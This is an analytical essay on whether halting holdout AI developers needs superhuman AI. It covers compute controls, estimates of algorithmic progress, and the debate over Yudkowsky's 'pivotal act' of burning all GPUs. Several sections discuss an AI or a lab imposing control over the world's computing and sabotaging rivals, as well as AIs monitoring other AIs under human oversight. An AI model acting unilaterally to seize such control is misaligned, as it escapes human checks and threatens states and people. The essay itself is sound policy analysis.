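# Whether stopping holdout AI developers requires superhuman capability

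## What is a holdout, and what would it mean to stop one?

Many AI researchers, and lately some heads of AI companies, want governments to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Any such plan has to deal with holdouts. A holdout is a state, firm, group or individual that continues dangerous AI development after others have agreed to stop or a government has ordered everyone to. Even one holdout could matter a great deal, because the harm that advocates of a halt fear most would spread beyond the country that caused it.

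That harm is loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on course to make such a system safe before somebody builds it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is too high to accept. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. "Dangerous development" also covers more than superintelligence itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, includes any system that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. A model that automates AI research would qualify even if it could do no direct harm.

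The idea has gained some support in the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They gave a version of the holdout problem as their reason, saying that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

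### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Making one takes chips, a great deal of computation on those chips, algorithms, data, and people who know how to combine them. A government that wants to stop a holdout can try to cut off any of these.

Chips are the easiest to control. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the machines needed to fabricate them. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of these chips, too many to buy or run inconspicuously. Chips are also physical goods, so a government can withhold them and count them. The usual unit for counting is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times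 the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

During training, the chips adjust the model's parameters (or "weights"), the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since training compute is a single number, a law can put a ceiling on it. A halt agreement is an international agreement to stop AI development beyond a set limit, with means of checking compliance. Scher and colleagues base their proposed agreement on a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per training run. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that.

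Algorithms and data determine how much capability a developer gets for each operation. Algorithmic progress means improving methods and data so that a model reaches the same capability with less training compute. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020, yet scores far higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Some of the gain in cases like this comes from better data. One source of better data is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

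Holdouts benefit from this more than pioneers do, because they can use methods that others have already found. The relevant measure for them is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability. Because of this progress, a cap on compute alone won't fully contain capabilities. Scher and colleagues point out that if a treaty limits only chips or only algorithms, capabilities will keep rising through the other, so they would restrict some research as well. Data is harder to restrict because so much of it is public, though the owner of a strong model can try to limit who collects its outputs.

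Researchers are a possible point of control because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. That is few enough for officials to interview them, and for others to notice if some suddenly disappeared into a secret programme. Barnett says this control could fail if researchers moved to a country that does not cooperate, or if AI systems took over the research.

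All of these controls act before or during training, and they lose most of their effect afterwards. A finished model is a file, around a terabyte in size for the largest open models. According to Barnett, training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. No one yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it.

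### States, firms and small groups

**Rival states** are the best-equipped holdouts. They own or can commandeer data centres, run classified sites, and can turn inspectors away. Some will never join an agreement. Others may join but run a covert project, meaning AI development that they hide from the other parties. A party could also attempt a breakout, dropping the pretence of compliance to advance quickly before others can respond. In each case the state needs a large stock of chips out of reach of monitoring, electricity to run them, capable researchers and enough time to finish. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a prohibition takes effect, or refuse to let anyone track the chips in military data centres. Barnett thinks a handful of refusing states might still be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, as long as they do not hold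 too much hardware.

**Firms that move or hide** are weaker, since a firm cannot keep the police out of its own building. It needs either a government that will leave it alone or computing power that the authorities don't notice. If it gets that protection by moving abroad, the problem becomes the host state. If it hides at home, it could buy smuggled chips, which leave few formal records, or use distributed training, which splits one large run across many small sites, each below the size that triggers monitoring.

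**Small groups using open-weight models** cannot afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but they can modify one that someone else has trained. They need the published weights, a modest number of chips and the skill to make the changes. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. How much harm such a group could do depends almost entirely on what others have released. Barnett would let people keep running existing models, judging that none of them is catastrophically dangerous yet, but thinks that if someone released a dangerous model that fits on an unmonitored cluster, stopping its use could become effectively impossible.

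### What the enforcers have to work with

Enforcement can rely on human institutions alone. Inspectors visit sites, customs officers trace shipments, intelligence agencies watch power consumption, and governments impose sanctions on violators. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which relies mostly on such institutions. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, code and computing logs. The precedent is nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases.

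Institutions can also use AI whose work people can still check. In the same proposal, inspectors may direct AI agents to read large amounts of company data and pass possible violations to a human. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a more ambitious scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AIs as able as the best human minds work in closely guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and refer anything suspicious to people.

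Both arrangements are legible enforcement, meaning measures that human officials can understand, check and justify. Enforcement would not be legible if it relied on an AI whose plans people could not check. For example, an AI might propose to disable every unauthorised AI chip on earth by a method that no engineer could evaluate. Officials could reject the plan, but if they approved it, they would have to take it on trust.

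People disagree about whether stopping holdouts requires superhuman capability, meaning the ability to do it better than the best human experts and institutions. Those who think it does often have in mind a pivotal act, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for one action that changes the world enough to prevent later AI projects from causing catastrophe. Humans could still check some superhuman work. For example, an AI might be far better than any intelligence agency at finding hidden data centres, but inspectors could still visit the sites it identified. The hard case is a plan that nobody can verify before it takes effect, because using it safely would require the trustworthy AI that a halt is supposed to give people time to develop.

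### Success as time bought

Enforcement can succeed without stopping every holdout forever. MIRI describes the purpose of its treaty as breathing room, and the sensible measure of success is how much later a dangerous system arrives than it would have without enforcement. To stop a violation, enforcers have to act within the response window, the time between the start of the violation and the point at which a response comes too late.

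Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A US–Chinese halt that nobody enforced on the rest of the world would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A global halt could last decades. The two shorter figures are guesses from 2025 about how far competitors lag behind the frontier, and reaching superintelligence could take longer than catching up. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the scenario that Alexander describes, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay falls between the estimates for a US–Chinese halt and a global one.

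Two years would be enough to finish some useful work, such as the monitoring technology for the *AI 2040* deal, which Alexander reports would take one or two years to get ready. It would probably not be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe, if that problem is as hard as MIRI believes. Scher and colleagues think even five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. The essay Lifland is answering, also by Amodei, calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

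A long halt is also risky. Alexander notes that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a state training AI on the chips they miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

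A little arithmetic shows what separates a short delay from a long one. Suppose a dangerous system takes $N$ chips to train today, inspectors reliably find every cluster larger than $m$ chips, and the number required falls by a factor of $r$ each year. The smallest dangerous cluster then slips below the inspectors' limit after

$$T = \frac{\ln(N/m)}{\ln r}$$

years. Take Barnett's 10,000 to 100,000 chips for $N$ and the draft treaty's 16 for $m$. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites, $T$ comes to six to eight years. At sixtyfold, the fast end, it is about two. To get 25 years or more, $r$ would have to drop to around 1.3. These figures assume that training takes equally long on equally good chips, and that today's largest clusters are about what a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. Still, on these numbers chip controls alone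 do not buy decades. Something also has to slow the algorithms.

### The argument in four steps

The case for superhuman capability, in its simplest form, runs as follows.

1. Some actors will not stop.
2. The compute they need keeps falling.
3. Measures that people can check cannot keep up with that fall.
4. Therefore only superhuman capability can stop everyone.

Premise 1 is easy to believe as a forecast of what actors will want. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. Chinese experts in the article see the American talk of slowing down as an attempt to contain China. But an actor that refuses to stop is only a danger if it can also get the chips, people and time it needs. That depends on how large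 a secret state project could grow, what small groups can do with open-weight models, and what pressure works on a state that openly refuses.

Premise 2 raises the questions of how fast the requirement falls and whether it would keep falling if the leading developers, who do much of the research, stopped.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Testing it requires working out what checkable enforcement would consist of, and whether officials would find a violation and respond to it within the response window. The time limit also matters, because legible enforcement might be certain to fail eventually but still last fifteen years, which might be long enough. In *AI 2040*, for example, humans handle enforcement until around 2040. Once people are confident that their AIs are trustworthy, they give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, partly so that no government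 can defect from the deal.

Even if all three premises are true, step 4 does not strictly follow. Checkable measures would fail, but a superhuman system might fail too, its builders might be unable to trust it, or the holdouts might have their own first. The inference also ignores the possibility that a leading country could leave the holdouts running and try to stay far enough ahead to limit the effects of whatever they build.

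## Why do some argue that only superhuman capability would be enough?

The best-known case for this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, in his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Most of the essay concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to solve. In a few numbered points near the start, he turns to holdouts and asks what would stop the next laboratory from building an unsafe AGI if one careful laboratory had already built a safe one.

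### From one safe project to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues that nothing stops other AI developers from catching up with the leader. Because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. His usual example of the next one is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he describes as openly disdainful of AI safety and which he expects to catch up in about six months. In September 2021, he had put the gap at three months to two years in an online debate hosted by MIRI with Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance and was more hopeful. Even if every powerful developer held back, Yudkowsky thinks this would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped completely worldwide.

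So somebody has to use the gap to stop everyone else, and that takes a great deal of power because the other developers don't want to stop and have roughly the same abilities as whoever is trying to make them. An AI that made public debate better informed, for example, would leave them free to carry on. This is why Yudkowsky calls for a pivotal act.

He then considers doing it with an AI too weak to be dangerous. Such an AI would be safe even if nobody had solved alignment, but he thinks it would also be too weak to help. He compares it to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop a developer like Facebook. When people suggest using AI only for some harmless-sounding task, he usually answers that either the task requires dangerous abilities or completing it would not prevent the next developer from ending the world.

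He also rules out the remaining option, that people do it themselves, because if they could, they would have no reason to wait for AI. He told Ngo that if the act "didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now".

The act therefore needs an AI that can work out things its makers can't. Such an AI could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to align it correctly the first time, because they couldn't practice an operation of that size over and over. Yudkowsky does not conclude that some laboratory should go ahead. He thinks none is close to meeting even his own low standard, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

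A little notation makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. Let $P$ be the capability it takes to stop everyone, $H$ what people can do with the tools they have, and $S$ the most that an AI can do while staying safe without alignment. A safe AI would make the difference only if

$$H < P \le S.$$

Yudkowsky claims that $P$ is greater than both $H$ and $S$. He infers $P > H$ because nobody has stopped AI development, and $P > S$ mainly because nobody has thought of a suitable task for a weak AI. Both inferences are open to doubt. The notation also represents capability as a single quantity, which it isn't, and $H$ as fixed, although what people can do depends a good deal on how hard they try.

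### Why "burn all GPUs"?

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. In the version he gave Ngo, an AGI designs molecular-scale machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, and melt every GPU on earth without affecting anything else.

He does not propose doing this and calls it unrealistic. The machines would have to work in the open world, among people, bacteria and vital equipment, and aligning a system to manage that would be far harder than necessary. He says he has an easier act in mind but won't describe it, because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people are willing to discuss seriously. He uses "burn all GPUs" to discuss how much power is required without having to defend a real plan, and describes it as a mild overestimate.

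Yudkowsky also uses the example to test clever ideas for aligning AI. He asks whether an idea would work on a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, most ideas fail, either because the resulting system would be too weak to do this or because the idea would not make a system that capable safe.

The test is reliable only if the estimate is close. If stopping everyone takes only slightly less than burning all GPUs, an idea that fails the test is probably useless. If it takes much less, for instance because governments could pressure the few companies that make advanced chips, some ideas that fail the test would have been good enough. Readers can't check how mild the overestimate is, because Yudkowsky hasn't disclosed the lesser act he has in mind.

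### Does it matter that nobody has named a weaker act?

Yudkowsky observes that nobody in his community has named a "pivotal weak act", meaning a task that a passively safe AI could do, that would keep others from destroying the world, and that people couldn't already do without it. He says this is because no such act exists, and that there was never any reason to expect one.

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there, but how much evidence depends on who looked and where. The searchers were mostly a small group interested in AI alignment, looking for one act by one developer. His conditions also narrow the search by excluding anything people can already do, however effective, and anything that requires a dangerous AI. That leaves only tasks slightly too hard for people but just within reach of a safe AI. If stopping everyone were only a little too hard for people, a modest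 AI might well be enough. There would be nothing to find only if it were far too hard for them, which is the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky considered one kind of superhuman AI that might be fairly safe. He told Ngo that if someone could save the world by producing a machine-readable proof of a theorem, he would drop everything and pursue that, because a system could perhaps become superhuman at formal proof without becoming an agent that seeks to change the world. He could not think of a theorem whose proof would save the world. In a comment on a paper Ngo wrote after the first debates, he said he was comfortable with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, since that would have no path to a pivotal impact.

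That seems right, since a proof of the hypothesis would not stop a holdout. But Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems well before it could take over the world. If so, $S$ could be well above $H$ in at least one field, and the question is whether the same could happen in any field that helps with enforcement. A computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Some enforcement work is similar, since inspectors can check an AI's tip about a hidden data centre. Such a tip wouldn't stop every holdout, so it isn't a pivotal weak act, but it could reduce the work people have to do themselves.

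A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, made another suggestion, which was to use AGI to emulate human brains and then run thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. This would destroy nobody's property, but an AI that can work out how to emulate a human brain is hardly weak. The example shows how easily a proposal can end up requiring a strong AI, so it supports Yudkowsky's argument more than it undermines it.

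### Unable or unwilling?

People may be able to stop AI development but not want to, so not having done so doesn't show that they can't. As a rough way to measure the difference, Ngo's paper ranks past efforts by how much "competent power" they required of the United States. Bans on chemical and biological weapons came lowest, followed by the response to COVID, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate policy and the Apollo programme, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak. The two world wars came highest.

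Ngo then offered what he called wild speculations about where some AI policies would fall on this scale. He thought the United States and China could keep any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much effort as the weapons bans took. Enforcing a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy might take the two countries about as much effort as the fight against climate change.

Yudkowsky called the first of these wholly false. He thought that because AI is easier to build than chemical or biological weapons and more profitable, stopping other countries would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, including credible threats of military action against former allies. He wrote that effort on the scale of the Second World War "starts to buy significant amounts of time", but that governments would not come close to it before the world ended.

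This is a large concession, because people fought the Second World War without AI, so an effort on that scale does not require superhuman capability. If such an effort would buy significant time, then $H$ at full effort is much higher than $H$ at the effort governments were making in 2021, and Yudkowsky is in effect predicting that governments won't try.

In a later conversation, Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Yudkowsky conceded that if governments controlled all the chips used to train neural networks, the great powers could keep AGI locked up through seven years of progress at that rate. This assumed that AGI resembled nuclear weapons in two ways: nobody would be tempted to make it more powerful, and everyone would know the point at which it became catastrophic. He doesn't think AGI would meet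 either condition, because a stronger system earns more money and nobody knows where the danger begins. He also worried that a new approach to AI might eventually force governments to control individual GPUs.

A 44-fold improvement over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, well below the threefold to sixtyfold range that Barnett cites, so the concession would cover a shorter period today. Still, two of Yudkowsky's worries, the temptation and the unmarked threshold, are reasons governments might not want to enforce a ban or might not see the need in time, but they don't show that governments would lack the means to enforce it.

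Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Ngo imagined someone with Yudkowsky's outlook in the 1930s predicting that within thirty years of the first nuclear bomb, people would be able to build one in the back yard, and that governments would not be competent enough to prevent it. Ngo admitted that he could not have refuted this at the time. Yudkowsky agreed that things had gone surprisingly well with nuclear weapons, which he attributed to scarce uranium, centrifuges that were hard to build, and great powers that had no interest in letting the technology spread. The researcher Carl Shulman contrasted the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which provided for verification that worked, with the treaty on biological weapons, which had none because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. In that comparison, the governments' interest made more difference than their technical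 ability.

A reasonable answer is that other people's unwillingness is a real constraint on a small laboratory or research institute, and calling it "political" doesn't make it easier to change. Christiano (whose main reply comes below) agrees that a ban on powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed under easier conditions. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would meet such a challenge at about even, and the response to COVID made him more pessimistic.

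Even so, the distinction affects what people should do. Only better technology can help with a lack of ability, but evidence, persuasion or an accident that frightens governments might also help with a lack of will. A commenter on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) described this as a trade-off, in which a plan with more political ability needs less technical ability, and vice versa. On that view, there is no single value of $P$ that an AI has to reach.

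### Who would have to act

Critch wrote that essay to answer people who took Yudkowsky's argument as advice to laboratories. He had heard dozens of them argue that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that in the second he would say "the world" lets other projects continue rather than "the group". He rejects the conclusion because a group that has AGI doesn't have to stop the others itself. Well before it has AGI, its systems will probably be able to do things that surprise influential outsiders, and it can show them. Some of those outsiders will then help to regulate the technology.

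He also argues that intending to act alone does harm long before anyone has the means to do it. A laboratory that plans to disable its competitors has to hire people willing to break into other companies' systems or wreck their equipment. Such people will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and as the group grows they will start to distrust each other. When staff leave, the plan will leak. Rival laboratories will then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and will take more risks to finish first, so the plan makes the race it was meant to end more likely.

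Critch offers this as a prediction and gives no examples, but the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether the plan would work. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI companies building and using them.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be pivotal, and takes it as a reason not to look for a single act. Many institutions could together bring about the same outcome. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies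 each built a part of it. A process can go forward piece by piece, so no single step changes the whole world, and it causes less alarm.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter asked what would happen when the US-based system detected a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

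These are good questions, and Critch had chosen to set aside whether his immune system would work. But they count against his example more than against the general idea. As Yudkowsky says, several institutions acting together still have to coerce those who refuse. But states already do that routinely, and a coalition of states starts with powers that no laboratory has. Critch needed a version with the details filled in.

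Some readers thought Critch had also misjudged his opponents. One wrote that his opponents weren't committing a fallacy but were much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions to act. A commenter in another discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* granted that the intention to act alone might cause problems, but thought the real question was whether aiming for such an act would do more good than harm. The answer depends on the odds of political success, and neither side had much evidence about those in 2022. The signs since then are mixed. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have asked for help in controlling the pace of development, as Critch might have hoped, but the Speaker of the US House has rejected a moratorium.

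### Many smaller contributions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he lists three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger without any one decisive step. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" (easy opportunities that nobody has yet taken) that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, an AI trying to get rich by trading would gain less in a market where other AIs already traded well.

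Only the second of these would do much to stop holdouts, since it could give governments a reason to act. Better alignment research helps developers who choose to use it, but a reckless holdout may not. Using up free energy doesn't stop the holdout, but it makes the holdout's system less dangerous.

Yudkowsky had already rejected the first suggestion when Ngo made it in 2021. He said an AI that solves alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and that both are more dangerous than designing molecular machines. He argued that a laboratory able to build such an AI safely should use its skill on an easier pivotal act. Christiano disagrees. He expects AI to help substantially with research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, because developers train their systems to do impressive things, and a system able to build molecular machines would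 come after many that could do slightly less. He also thinks people could check much of this work, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. If he is right, AI could contribute a good deal to enforcement while officials still understood what they were approving.

Christiano also objects that a laboratory that could forcibly restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order. Existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. He finds it odd that Yudkowsky believes building such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, yet treats this as more realistic than persuading governments. Christiano accepts that a political success on this scale would be historically unusual, but thinks it much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. Ngo had made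 a related complaint, that the framing of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". If only one huge and dangerous step counts as a solution, the situation will look hopeless whatever smaller steps are available.

### What happens after the chips melt

Even if the machines melted the chips, the factories and engineers needed to make new ones would still be there, and people would want their computers back. So the AI, or whoever controls it, would have to keep stopping people from rebuilding.

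Yudkowsky accepts that a temporary setback would not be enough. When someone suggested a nuclear strike on every chip factory, he said it would not count as pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms until the old chips were enough. His example of an act that would count is closer to a permanent regime than to a single attack. A swarm of machines would melt the existing GPU farms and then prevent anyone from connecting more than one GPU until somebody chose to lift the restriction.

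Running that regime would mean competing with the whole chip industry. Engineers could study which features the machines looked for and design a chip that escaped detection. Developers could use ordinary processors, which can do much of the same work less efficiently, or spread a computation over many small computers. Defenders of the idea answer that anyone able to melt every GPU could also deal with these countermoves. That is probably true, but the actor would need enough power to supervise the world's computing for as long as the danger lasted, which Christiano thinks states would fight to prevent.

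Another critic expected the nearest government to simply arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as it acted. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to solve this part either. The best he could suggest was a secret team inside a laboratory, or an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore. The critic doubted that a small state could resist pressure from larger ones. A government or a coalition of governments would be in a much stronger position, but the plan would then start to look like enforcement by states.

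The capability needed also depends on what counts as success. Yudkowsky's circle defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and by that standard a ten-year delay achieves little unless somebody uses it well. One of his critics disagreed, arguing that if AI would otherwise kill everyone in six months to two years, ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Yudkowsky says that people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that unlimited time with only one try would still be a terrible challenge, so he wouldn't regard a delay as a solution. Advocates of a halt aim to buy time, so they need only enough power to produce a useful delay, which may be far less than it takes to burn all GPUs and keep them burned.

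### Has MIRI changed its mind?

In 2025 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, proposed that governments stop holdout AI developers. It judged that its draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. The treaty relies on inspectors and limits on chips and research, and does not require superhuman AI. The proposal is a reversal in one respect.

Much of *AGI Ruin* is compatible with the treaty. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful would only delay the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere, and the treaty is meant to slow both. He had also told Ngo that a wartime level of effort would buy significant time. He never said that such an effort was physically impossible, so MIRI could propose one without contradicting him. But in 2022 he took the politics as more or less fixed and considered what technology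 could do about it, whereas MIRI's treaty proposal assumes that alignment will stay unsolved for the foreseeable future and relies on changing the politics.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if stopping everyone didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now, and that no act within human power seemed to exist. If the treaty would have been enough in 2025, that claim was wrong, because such an act did exist and governments simply hadn't agreed to it. Their failure to act was then no evidence that the task was beyond them. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky has retracted the claim, because Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty and an institute's staff need not agree with its founder on everything. But anyone who accepts MIRI's judgement of the treaty can no longer use his claim to show that only superhuman capability would be enough.

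This judgement depends on the date. If algorithms keep improving and chips keep spreading, a treaty that would have worked in 2025 may not work in 2030, and $P$ could eventually rise above anything that people can do. Yudkowsky's argument would then be correct, though it would still have been wrong about the earlier years, when there was time to act on it. How soon that could happen depends first on how quickly the computing power needed for a dangerous system is falling.

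## How fast does the computing power needed for a dangerous system fall?

Suppose a capability takes $C_0$ FLOP of training compute today, and better methods and data cut the requirement by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}.$$

At $r = 3$, a training run that needs 900 chips today would need 300 next year and 100 the year after. Researchers often express this rate as a halving time, which is about seven and a half months for a threefold yearly fall and about two months for a sixtyfold one. Over three years, the requirement falls 27-fold at the slower rate and 216,000-fold at the faster one.

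Both rates appear in the literature, and the error bars that Epoch AI collected for its review run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of this spread is noise, and the rest arises because researchers have measured several different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

### Pioneers and followers

Scher (2025), who is also lead author on MIRI's draft treaty, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the best models if compute did not grow. It is hard to measure because it requires estimating results nobody has observed, such as how well a 2018 method would have performed with a 2025 compute budget. Catch-up progress is how quickly others match an existing capability with less compute, which is easier to measure because researchers can observe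 it.

Holdouts benefit from catch-up progress when a pioneer has already built the system. They can copy the pioneer's methods and perhaps distill its model, and they know from the start that the capability is achievable. If governments halt development before anybody has built a dangerous system, a holdout can catch up only to the point where everyone stopped. Beyond that point it has to make the advances itself, so estimates of catch-up progress may be too high.

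### Estimates near threefold

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a little under a threefold fall each year (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Their 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly a two- to sixfold fall a year, the same range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives. With newer data, the study's interval has widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

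Ho and colleagues counted only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Their data also end before developers began to rely heavily on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason at length or use tools. Their result is best read as a description of that earlier period.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different method and reached a similar figure, about 3.5-fold a year. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. They compared larger and smaller models within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to see how much the horizon lengthens with extra compute, and used the result to estimate the contribution of better methods. Their interval is also wide, from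 about twofold to fortyfold.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. They calculated the price of completing a whole test by multiplying archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the amount of text each model read and wrote. Among the models offering the best value, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

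Cheaper chips and stiffer competition explain part of that fall, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both. They looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided by the yearly fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold, which left a fall of roughly threefold a year from better algorithms. The rate varied greatly with the difficulty of the target. Across all models, the price of a score in the top range on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 31-fold a year, while the price of a score in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

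A more recent study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found a faster fall in prices. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing itself, so cheaper chips cannot explain most of it. But these prices don't measure how much compute a holdout would need to train a model.

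### Estimates of tenfold and above

Scher measured catch-up progress in training compute directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. The capability scores came from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the company Artificial Analysis, and the compute estimates came from Epoch AI. For each of several scores on the index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

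One of the slopes implies that the computing power needed falls 30,000-fold each year, and another implies only a twofold fall. Scher weighted each capability level by how informative it seemed and got a weighted mean of about 60-fold a year. The median was 16-fold. Scher's overall judgement, which also considers earlier studies, is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

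The median is a better guide to these data than the mean, because the 30,000-fold slope pulls up the mean but hardly affects the median. Scher's result is also more robust than it looks. When a critic blamed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models notorious for using compute inefficiently, Scher removed both and still got a weighted mean of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The two disagreed much more about the method than about their forecasts for the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release, which Scher expected to fall 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

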